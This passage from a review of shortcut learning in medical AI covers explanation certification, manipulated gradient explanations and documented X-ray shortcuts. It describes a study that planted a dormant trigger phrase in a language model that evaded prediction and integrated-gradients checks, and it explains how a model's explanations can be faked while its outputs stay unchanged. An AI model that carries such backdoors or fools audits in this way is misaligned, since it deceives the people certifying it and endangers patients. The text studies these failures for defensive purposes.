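Two published theorems address the freedom that makes f possible, and each holds something different fixed. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) starts from equal predictions. Its separation theorem states that two models can agree on every quantity computable from the inputs, labels and outputs of the cases used to certify a model, including accuracy, AUC and calibration, yet differ in their sensitivity to the inputs and in their accuracy after deployment. No test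 based only on such quantities can therefore tell the two models apart better than chance.

The proof adds an input that is zero in every certification case. The reliable model ignores this dormant input, and the compromised model gives it a large weight, which has no effect while the input is zero. In a numerical check on synthetic data with a weight of 8, the two models made identical predictions, with an accuracy of 0.824 and a calibration error of 0.0199. When the dormant input became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 0.409.

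This formalizes the argument about the tied scores. The compromised model, which corresponds to the mark-only score, has the right values but the wrong gradient on the certification cases. The planted weight adds 8 to the gradient at every input, so computing the full gradient for one ordinary case would reveal it. The theorem therefore shows that gradients can carry information that predictions lack, but f is a counterexample to the stronger claim that correct gradients on the certification cases are enough.

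Much then depends on where the tester computes the gradients. To measure what they call explanation fidelity, Shakhovska and colleagues average the size of each input's gradient over a reference distribution and compare the resulting profile with the reliable model's. A fidelity of 1 means the two profiles have the same proportions. In the numerical check, the planted weight reduced fidelity from 1.00 to 0.19. Their supplement requires the reference distribution to cover every input, so it can include combinations outside the certification data.

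For f, the result depends on the reference distribution. If it consists of development patients, the profile is (1, 0) and fidelity is 1. If v and s vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average response is about 0.15 to severity and 0.95 to the mark, and fidelity drops to about 0.15. The explanation check works in the second case because it uses discordant inputs.

Shakhovska and colleagues report a failure of this kind in one of their experiments. They adapted a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, and planted a rare trigger phrase in some of the training messages. On clean messages, neither the prediction checks nor a profile built from integrated gradients revealed the trigger. Once the poisoning was strong enough, adding the phrase to messages that were not widely forwarded made the model misclassify at least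 99% of them. The researchers present this as a boundary case and say their theorem does not imply that every explanation check will reveal every dormant failure. Each poisoning level had only one training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Their results with a simpler text classifier are more favourable. As the poisoning grew stronger, the explanation profile drifted further from its reference, from 0.10 to 0.18, while accuracy on matched validation data improved. But elsewhere in the work they accept drift of up to 0.20, so even the most heavily poisoned classifier would not have been flagged by that standard.

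### Equal behaviour, altered explanations

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) also keep the model's behaviour on the data fixed, but ask how far someone could alter the explanation. They assume real data lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. For instance, most arrangements of pixels look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like an X-ray. Training determines the model's values on that surface and therefore its slopes along it. They prove that any smooth function on the surface can be extended to the whole space with freely chosen slopes at right angles to the surface.

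So for any classifier, there is another with the same outputs on all the data and a gradient explanation close to almost anything its maker wants. After rescaling, the mean squared difference from the desired explanation is at most d/D, where d is the dimension of the surface and D is the number of inputs. This bound can be very small for an image with many thousands of pixels. For the scanner classifier it is one half, but the one free direction, in which s rises as v falls, is enough to turn the explanation (0, 1) into (1, 0).

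Their simplest illustration is a bank's loan model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, the tax each applicant pays, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. In a gradient explanation, the decision now appears almost entirely financial, although the model discriminates exactly as before.

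They did much the same with image networks, retraining them to keep their outputs while producing explanations in the shape of the number 42. Accuracy on the test images fell by less than one percentage point. Several gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, could produce the false explanation from a single retrained network.

Applied to the scanner classifier, this kind of manipulation produces f by keeping the mark-only score's values on the line and replacing its gradient there with (1, 0). The linear trick from the loan example would not work here, because adding v − s to the mark-only score gives v, which is the correct function. The manipulator needs a correction that fades far from the line, such as the one in f. The two models also harm different people. The bank's model treats women unfairly within the data it was built on, so comparing men and women with equal incomes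 would expose it, whereas all the errors of f concern patients whom the development data do not include.

This difference limits the remedy that Anders and colleagues propose. They project each explanation onto the data surface, keeping the part that points along the surface and discarding the part at right angles to it. Two models with the same outputs on the data then have the same projected gradient, so manipulating the discarded part has no effect. In the loan example, men and women occur at every income, so gender varies along the surface and the projection keeps its weight of 0.9, which makes the bias visible again.

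In the scanner example, the mark never varies separately from severity. Projecting either the target's gradient (1, 0) or the mark-only gradient (0, 1) onto the line v = s gives (0.5, 0.5). The projected explanation depends only on values that the labels already fix, so it is hard to manipulate but cannot show which of the two inputs the model uses.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of an explanation lies along the data surface in six image datasets, including chest X-rays for pneumonia and photographs for diabetic eye disease. The surfaces were estimated with autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct images. The raw gradient lay along the surface more than a random direction would, but less than explanations from the three other methods tested, including integrated gradients. The paper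 also showed that good performance on new images does not by itself align a network's gradients with the surface. The part of the gradient that the data do not determine is therefore present in ordinary trained networks, even when no one has tried to manipulate them.

They propose that an explanation must align with the surface to be meaningful. That may be reasonable for judging whether a heat map shows recognisable structure or noise, as people did in their user study. It would not help with the scanner mark, because the correct gradient (1, 0) and the mark-only gradient (0, 1) both have an alignment of 0.71 on their scale from 0 to 1. The gradient (0.5, 0.5), which gives the mark half the credit, has the highest possible alignment.

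## Why training favours the shortcut

Many functions fit the development data equally well, but training produces only one. Which one depends on how training adjusts the parameters and how prominent each cue is in the input. Neither factor depends on which cue is medically relevant.

### Training stops correcting a rule that fits

Training uses the loss gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes with each parameter. It computes this gradient over a batch of cases, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The input gradient measures how fast the score changes with each of the patient's inputs while the parameters stay fixed. If the labels give exact severity, the mark-only score f = s has no error on any development patient, so its loss gradient is zero and training does not change it. Its input gradient of (0, 1) shows that it relies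 on the mark, but ordinary training never computes the input gradient.

With yes-or-no labels, developers usually train on the log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model assigns to the correct label. Each case then influences the parameter updates in proportion to 1 − p. An untrained model gives p of about 0.5. Once the model uses the shortcut to reach p = 0.99 for every patient, 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so each case's influence is about 50 times weaker. The remaining updates don't discourage use of the shortcut, because they push p closer to 1, which the model can achieve by relying on the shortcut more.

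Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured how the loss gradient shrank during the training of a classifier of toxic online comments. For most comments, a misleading cue gave the right answer, and the gradient quickly fell to almost nothing. For the minority where the cue gave the wrong answer, the gradient started high and decayed later, as the model fitted those comments too. The scanner data include no patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so once the model has fitted the data, nothing in training corrects its reliance on the shortcut.

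### Why the easier cue gets more weight

A small linear model whose weights start at zero learns to weight the signal and the shortcut equally. Its score is f = av + bs. Each training step changes a in proportion to the error times v, and b in proportion to the error times s. Since v = s, the two changes are identical, and the weights rise together until a + b = 1. Training therefore stops at a = b = 0.5.

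The even split is also the minimum-norm fit, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Putting all the weight on severity gives 1² + 0² = 1, while the even split gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, the lowest of any pair that adds up to 1. But the even split is wrong for both patients from the empty cells. The seriously ill man without a strong mark (v = 0.8, s = 0.1) scores 0.45, and the woman with the broken hip (v = 0.2, s = 0.9) scores 0.55.

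If the two weights start at different values, the gap between them stays the same, because training on each development patient shifts both by the same amount. If the severity weight starts 0.2 higher, it ends at 0.6 and the other weight at 0.4. The man then scores 0.52 and the woman 0.48. Both scores are on the correct side of the threshold, but only because severity started with the larger weight.

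Suppose the mark is bright and covers many pixels, so that the classifier receives it as 3s instead of s. The weight b then changes three times as fast as a, and each unit of b adds three times as much to the score, so the mark's contribution grows nine times as fast as that of severity. Training ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, which gives f = 0.1v + 0.9s. The man scores 0.17 and the woman 0.83. Both cues are equally accurate in the development data, but the mark now supplies 90% of the score because it is more prominent. If the mark's input is multiplied by B instead of 3, its share of the score is B² / (1 + B²).

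A cue is easier to learn when it is prominent and when the rule connecting it to the label is simple. When several rules fit the data, training tends to settle on a simpler one, which is called simplicity bias. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) demonstrates this with a set of tiny colour images in which two rules always coincide. In every image of one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. Neither was true of any image in the other class. A network could use either rule to classify the images, but it learned the corner rule every time the researchers restarted training from new random weights.

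One suggested reason is that the rule about the three top pixels may take more examples to learn than the rule about the corners. With four colours available, the top pixels can all differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, but the corners can all match in only 4. Neither rule is the "right" one in these images. If the sign of disease were the simpler and more prominent cue, the tendency to learn such cues would help the developer.

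### A preference for the shortcut when the signal is perfect

A few discordant patients may not be enough to make a model learn the correct rule, even though that rule would then fit the data better than the mark-only rule. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that training can favour the shortcut even when the true feature predicts the label perfectly.

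In one experiment, a linear model was given 300 inputs. One was the true feature, always equal to the label (+1 or −1). Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label in 90% of training cases and was ten times larger than the true feature. The other 298 were random noise. After training on 1,000 cases, the model classified all of them correctly. On new cases in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. The final training loss was around one billionth, so incomplete training does not explain the poor accuracy.

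A case's margin is its label multiplied by its score, and it measures how far the case lies on the correct side of the threshold. Once a linear model has classified every case correctly, training on the log loss keeps enlarging the scores, and the proportions between the weights gradually approach those of the maximum-margin solution. That solution gives every case a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights, so it relies more on large inputs, which need less weight to produce the same margin. A weight of 1 on the true feature gives a margin of 1, but a weight of only 0.1 on the shortcut does the same for every concordant case.

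The model can use the noise inputs to memorise the discordant training cases without much harm to its predictions on other cases. Each case has its own random pattern across the 298 noise inputs. Adding one discordant case's pattern to the weights raises that case's margin by about 298 units, but typically moves any other case's margin up or down by only about √298, or 17 units. This memorisation did not help on new data, where accuracy was about 90% when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not.

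Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut ends up contributing more to the score than the true feature, with a probability that approaches 1 as the training set grows. The proof requires fewer than a tenth of the cases to be discordant, enough noise inputs for the number of discordant cases, and a large enough shortcut. It covers models with fewer parameters than training cases, which contradicts the common view that shortcut learning comes from having too many parameters. The theorem applies only to linear models, but neural networks behaved similarly in their experiments.

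Unlike the scanner data, their data include discordant cases. Without these, the model would have no exceptions to memorise and, ignoring the noise, the formula above would apply directly. With B = 10, the shortcut's share of the score would be 100/101, or 99%.

### Experiments with chest X-rays

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) started with 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, whom at least two clinicians had assessed for heart failure. They selected training and tuning cases so that heart failure coincided exactly with one other attribute, such as the patient's sex. In the test set of 111 patients, heart failure and the attribute were unrelated. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on a similar number of patients without the coincidence.

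When sex was the shortcut, the AUC for heart failure was 0.66, against 0.81 for the comparison network. In a repeat of the experiment with pneumonia, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert, two large public X-ray collections. In one version of the heart-failure experiment, the network had mostly learned to detect sex. Its output ranked patients by sex with an AUC of 0.92 and by heart failure with an AUC of only 0.59.

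One experiment varied how easy the shortcut was while keeping the patients the same. The images were blurred very slightly, with one filter strength for patients with heart failure and another for the rest. The experiment used three pairs of filters and measured how well a network could tell the filters in each pair apart. The table gives the AUC for heart failure when the filter no longer matched the diagnosis. A network trained without the link between filter and diagnosis had an AUC of 0.82.

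| Filter pair | AUC for telling the filters apart | Heart-failure AUC, network first trained on X-rays | Heart-failure AUC, network first trained only on everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Moderate | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Easy to tell apart | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

For the network already trained on many X-rays, easier shortcuts did more harm, and the hardest did none. The other network did badly even with the hardest shortcut, possibly because it had no existing features for detecting lung or heart disease, so even a faint difference in blur was relatively easy to learn.

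Ease of detection doesn't explain every result. A network can detect a pacemaker with an AUC of 0.97, yet making pacemakers coincide with heart failure did not lower performance. Only 9% of patients had a pacemaker, so the estimated effect on performance is very uncertain.

These experiments also don't isolate what training does when two rules fit the development data equally well. The X-ray signs of heart failure are imperfect, and even the comparison network reached only 0.81. When sex and diagnosis coincide, a network that can read a patient's sex almost perfectly gets a better development score by using it. Part of the effect is therefore structural failure in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues. The tiny colour images used by Ross and colleagues give cleaner evidence that training favours one perfect rule over another.

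Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, planted a more visible shortcut. They assigned a symbol to each of five findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and stamped symbols on 90% of their training X-rays. On 90% of the stamped images, the symbols matched the patient's findings. On the rest, they matched the findings the patient did not have. The symbols were therefore right on about 81% of all training images, wrong on 9% and missing from 10%.

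On 234 CheXpert images labelled by three radiologists, the network had an average AUC of 1.000 when every image that showed a finding carried the correct symbol. The average was 0.001 when only images without the finding carried the symbol. An AUC near zero means that the network ranked almost every image without the finding above almost every image with it.

The network had still learned real signs of disease, which it used when an image had no symbol to follow. Its AUC on unmarked images was 0.872, about the same as the 0.866 of a network trained without marks. Testing it only on unmarked X-rays would therefore not have revealed that it relied on the symbol.

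Further training on clean images did little to change this. Palepu and Beam trained the network for another 100 passes through about 2,200 unmarked CheXpert images, after which its AUC was 0.992 with matching symbols and 0.012 with reversed ones. Unlike discordant cases, images without a symbol provide no evidence that the symbol is misleading, so training on them is unlikely to remove the network's response to it.

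### Whether training could produce the gradient-correct function

Training might never produce the function f built earlier, which has the target's values and gradients on every development patient. The evidence so far supports this doubt for ordinary training. The linear models all respond visibly to the mark, and explanation methods exposed the shortcuts in the trained networks. Ross and colleagues identified the pixels their network used from its gradients. Palepu and Beam's integrated-gradients maps showed the network apparently relying only on the symbols when they were present. A function like f must also change its behaviour sharply just outside the development data, and nothing in ordinary training requires that.

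Saturation is one way to get part of the way there. A network can pass a feature through a curve that levels off, so that the feature contributes heavily to the score but a slight change in it has almost no effect. Consider the score

f₂(v, s) = 0.2v + 0.8 / (1 + exp(−20(s − 0.5))).

The classifier labels every development patient correctly. When severity and the mark are both 0.9, the score is 0.98 and its gradient is 0.2 for severity and 0.005 for the mark, so the classifier appears to respond almost entirely to severity. But if the mark weakens to 0.1 while severity stays at 0.9, the score drops to 0.18.

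Saturation only partly hides the model's reliance on the mark. For patients within about 0.2 of the threshold, the curve is steep and the gradient shows that the mark dominates. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) would also attribute 0.80 of the 0.98 to the mark, because the path crosses the steep part of the curve. Saturation could mislead a developer who looked only at plain gradients for clear-cut cases. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary and are then a poor guide to which inputs matter.

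(Saturation of the final probability is a different matter. It shrinks the gradients for severity and the mark by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same.)

A more direct approach is to control the gradients during training. Ross and colleagues did this to remedy shortcuts, using the kind of penalty that Heo and colleagues later examined. The training loss is the usual log loss plus the squared gradients at the inputs marked as irrelevant. When they penalised the corners of the tiny colour images, the network switched to the top-row rule. Annotating 50 images, 0.2% of the dataset, was enough if every training batch included some of them. However, they judged the switch by where the large gradients lay, and a function like f would pass that test.

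In another test, which measured behaviour, they put a grey square in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Penalising gradients in the squares stopped the network from using this shortcut, and test accuracy returned to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

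Results elsewhere have been less encouraging. Of these studies, the two-input demonstration by Heo and colleagues comes closest to producing f by training, but the irrelevant input still affected the classification despite the penalty. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested how often better explanations go with better behaviour. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. They compared two families of training methods that both use an outline of the clothing.

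Methods that pushed the explanation towards the clothing raised the share of attribution inside the clothing's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training the network instead on copies showing only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although explanations improved less. This method worked best for squares and backgrounds, which can be removed using an outline, and less well for the colour cast, which also covers the clothing.

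Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same random-shortcut images they used to measure the gains, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. In one case with a coloured square, a combination of methods improved accuracy and made the explanations highlight the clothing, but the explanations became less accurate about which pixels affected the output. The researchers conclude that training had changed the explanations more than the model's behaviour. Their images were synthetic and not medical, and the shortcut matched the label in at most 95% of cases.

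None of these studies documents a clinical model that matches f exactly. Ordinary training is more likely to produce something like the mark-only score, which a full gradient check can detect. The risk of a partial match is greatest when developers train a model to produce good gradients and then use those gradients as evidence that the model is safe.

### What remedies need

Many remedies change how much each case counts in training. Rebalancing shows the model rare combinations more often, and reweighting gives them a larger share of the loss. If signal and shortcut disagreed in five of the 1,000 development patients, training could show each of those five a hundred times. If they never disagree, as in the digit-and-photograph task of Lee and colleagues, there are no such cases to repeat or reweight.

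Some methods that appear to avoid this problem also depend on discordant cases. Puli and colleagues propose losses that penalise margins that are too large or too small, so that all cases end up with similar margins. In their linear setting, a model with exactly equal margins on all training cases must use only the true feature, because using the shortcut would raise the margin on some cases and lower it on others. If the shortcut always agrees with the label, as in the binary version of the scanner example, the mark-only rule also gives equal margins.

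Disentanglement divides a network's internal representation into two parts, one for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. It requires a shortcut label for every training case. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several versions on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. The mitigation methods improved classification when the disease and the shortcut were strongly correlated in the training data, and combining disentanglement with rebalancing worked best.

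Disentanglement aims to make each part of the representation predict its own label and to make the parts independent of each other. These aims conflict when the disease label and the shortcut label are always the same, because parts that predict their labels perfectly must share the information in that label. With 20% of patients ill, they share at least 0.72 bits, so they can't become independent without losing accuracy. A related method removes everything that predicts the shortcut, which here would also remove everything that predicts the disease.

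Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, adjust the risk scores and leave the representation unchanged. They argue that a model learns a separate baseline risk for patients with and without the shortcut, because the disease is more common in one group. Their method recalibrates the scores in each group as if the disease were equally common in both. Suppose 75% of patients with a mark and 25% of those without one are ill. A model that uses only the mark assigns risks of 0.75 and 0.25. After adjustment to a common prevalence of 50%, both become 0.5, so the mark no longer separates the groups.

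One test of recalibration used the chest-tube shortcut for collapsed lungs, with 75% of the training cases concordant. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.995 on concordant test patients and 0.23 on discordant ones. Recalibration brought both to 0.73. The network was not retrained, so it must already have encoded real signs of disease that the shortcut outweighed in its original scores. But each test set had only 100 images, and a person or a program has to check every new patient for a chest tube before the method can adjust the score.

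The adjustment also has no solution in the scanner example, where everyone with a strong mark is ill and everyone else is well, because the formula divides by the share of healthy patients in the marked group, which is zero. Without healthy marked patients for comparison, no recalibration can recover how illness appears among marked patients.

When signal and shortcut coincide exactly, the remedies that can work use information from outside that data. Jabbour and colleagues first trained a network on public X-ray collections and then on diagnosing pneumonia, in data where pneumonia was unrelated to the shortcut. They froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on heart-failure data in which the shortcut coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. This raised the heart-failure AUC from 0.66 to 0.84 when the shortcut was age, and from 0.59 to 0.73 when it was sex. The pneumonia data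 in effect contained the discordant cases that the heart-failure data lacked, and features such as fluid in the lungs help diagnose both conditions.

The protection was partial. When sex was the shortcut, the network's output still ranked patients by sex with an AUC of 0.84, better than it ranked them by heart failure. With the easy blur filter, the heart-failure AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.69, well short of the 0.82 achieved when shortcut and diagnosis did not coincide. The researchers also varied the correlation between pneumonia and the filter from −1 to 1. A small correlation did little harm, but near either extreme most of the benefit disappeared for the easy and moderate filters. A developer who borrows features from another task therefore needs to know that the same shortcut is not strongly correlated with the label in that task.

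Written reports are another source. Palepu and Beam trained a network to match X-rays with their radiology reports, which describe the findings in far more detail than five yes-or-no labels. The network's AUC with reversed symbols was only 0.165, so the reports alone were not enough. After further training on clean images, its AUC rose to 0.648, compared with 0.012 for the ordinary network. Palepu and Beam note that the network still failed on almost half of the reversed examples.

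Generative classifiers learn what images of each class look like, whereas standard classifiers learn the probability of a disease given an image. To classify a new image, they choose the class under which it is most probable. They have to model the whole image, so they have to keep learning after they find one cue that predicts the label. In the toxic-comment experiment, their loss gradients did not fade. Li and colleagues also trained a generative classifier on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested it on slides from a fourth, where it was 90.8% accurate, compared with 78.3% for a standard classifier.

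The image versions of these models need a lot of computation because they have to run many times for each class to classify one image. Generative classifiers also don't always perform better than ordinary ones. In the toxic-comment task, a generative classifier raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. In a simulation, a simple generative method relied very little on the shortcut when the true feature was consistent, but did worse than an ordinary classifier when that feature varied more.

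Learning both cues also does not show which one is reliable. Linear discriminant analysis, the simple generative method in that simulation, calculates its weights by inverting a table of how the inputs vary together. When v and s are always equal, that table has no inverse, and the usual substitute (the pseudoinverse) gives severity and the mark equal weight. A generative model might at least assign a sick patient without a mark a low probability under both labels, which could prompt a doctor to look again. But choosing the right label for that patient would require information that the development data does not contain.

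## Shortcuts found in medical models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the shortcut or selected patients so that it coincided with the diagnosis. In the cases below, the coincidence was already in the data because of equipment, case mix, treatment or biology. Most of these studies date from 2018 to 2024 and examined research models, not products.

### Hospitals and equipment

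Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much a classifier can gain by recognising the hospital an X-ray came from. Their paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, is the preprint of the pneumonia study described earlier. Of the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University, which were not used in training.

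The network also had a lower AUC when tested on each of its training hospitals separately (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH) than on the pooled data. The pooled figure was higher because images with and without pneumonia often came from different hospitals, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

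A separate network, trained only to identify the source hospital, was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because many other parts of the image also revealed it. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 73% of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

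A network can identify the hospital from an image, so Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia classifier relies on that information. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who compared the two models on internal data would have chosen the one that did worse in Indiana.

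The risk remains even when all the data come from one hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient portable X-rays from its emergency department ones without error, and pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

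Some of the gap between hospitals may have other causes. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labeled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

The result was more extreme for hip fractures. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained classifiers on 17,587 hip X-rays and tested them on another 5,970, of which 207 showed a fracture. They also had records of each patient and of how the hospital had handled the case. The classifiers identified the scanner model from the image alone with an AUC of 1.00, but identified fractures with an AUC of only 0.78. Hospital variables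 such as the department and the scanner predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

The researchers then retested the fracture classifier on smaller sets in which patients with and without a fracture were increasingly alike:

| Patients without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
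| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of these and on hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last set the classifier did no better than guessing (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58), so it had learned almost nothing specific to fractures. (The perfect score in this study was for naming the scanner. *SHORTKIT-ML* retells it as the scanner predicting fractures perfectly.)

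In the same study, Badgeley and colleagues found a counterexample when they repeated the matching with a hip-fracture network that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. The network's AUC was 0.99 on both random and fully matched patients. They had fewer variables to match on in Adelaide, but a model that keeps an AUC of 0.99 after matching cannot have relied much on the matched variables. The results may differ because the first classifier used ready-made features from a network trained on everyday photographs, at a resolution of 299 by 299 pixels. Such features may capture a scanner's overall style better than a thin fracture line.

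Several research groups built early covid-19 detectors using X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any systematic difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly and could serve as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this arrangement in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, taking their 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and their negative images from the NIH collection. Networks trained on these data did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

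The researchers checked two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network did not cause it. The drop also persisted when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19 on it, which made the task more like the original one.

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues first made heat maps, which often highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of covid-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the odds about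 700-fold.

A second dataset, with all its images from the Valencia region, was meant to be a fairer test. Networks trained on it also did well on internal test images and poorly on the first dataset. Its positive images came from a collection covering several hospitals, and its negative images from a separate, earlier collection at a single hospital, so the label still coincided with the source of the image.

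Testing on outside data exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops predicting the label there. DeGrave and colleagues found that positive and negative images differed in patient positioning in a similar way in both of their datasets. Networks could also detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not been trained on. If sex or beam direction is related to covid-19 in both the training data and the outside data, a model that uses it will pass the external test. They therefore attribute only a minority of their networks' performance to real signs of disease. They measured the half of performance that was lost on outside data, but they inferred that shortcuts also account for part of the half that remained.

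More careful data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that can each detect only one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. These results do not cover other cues, such as text or positioning.

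Heat maps can also highlight a cue that a network does not need. Paul Yi and colleagues trained networks to separate normal from abnormal arm X-rays, using 40,561 images, many with text labels on them. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports that heat maps emphasised the text in 89% of 500 test images. A network given only the text had an AUC of 0.638, so the text carried some information about the diagnosis. Yet covering the text slightly raised the image network's AUC, from 0.844 to 0.857. The network could do at least as well without the shortcut, which is characteristic of an underspecified problem.

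In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a person avoided refried beans or beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US research project. Neither habit leaves a visible sign in the knee, so any success had to come from something else in the images. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the predictions were surprisingly accurate, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate.

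The researchers point to differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site. They had little success removing such cues because the networks then used others. Removing one known shortcut therefore doesn't ensure that the rest of the image is free of them. Equipment may not explain all of the accuracy, however. Sex, for example, could also contribute, since both beer drinking and knees may differ between men and women.

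### Traces of care

Chest tubes are the best-known trace of treatment for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest tube. He then recorded whether a tube was present for every collapsed lung in the test set.

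Drains were present in 80% of the collapsed lung cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The overall AUC therefore hid weaker performance in the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem without relying on a radiologist to suspect it. They grouped the positive test images by the network's internal features and compared the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few errors. The same method did not usefully separate a set of bone and joint X-rays, even though a person had already identified subgroups with different performance there.

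The difference in AUC doesn't prove reliance on the drain, because drained lungs may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence from CheXpert X-rays. Networks detected collapsed lungs less well in one sex than in the other, and drains were not equally common in men and women. Once the researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer significant. They conclude that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the gap that earlier studies had found. If the networks had not relied on drains, there would be no obvious reason for balancing them to change that gap.

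Skin cancer images contain similar cues. Winkler and colleagues tested how dermatologists' skin markings affect a network that distinguishes moles from melanomas. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* summarises their finding that the network upgraded several harmless moles to melanomas when there were markings beside them, and that its specificity dropped significantly. Physics World mentions another skin cancer network that responded to the rulers doctors include for scale.

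A cue can matter in one task and hardly at all in another. The melanoma study that summarises Winkler's result kept images with surgical markings in its data. Its network only had to separate early melanomas from invasive ones, all of which needed removal, so a marking did not distinguish harmless spots from dangerous ones. The researchers still saw a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the more suspicious melanomas more often.

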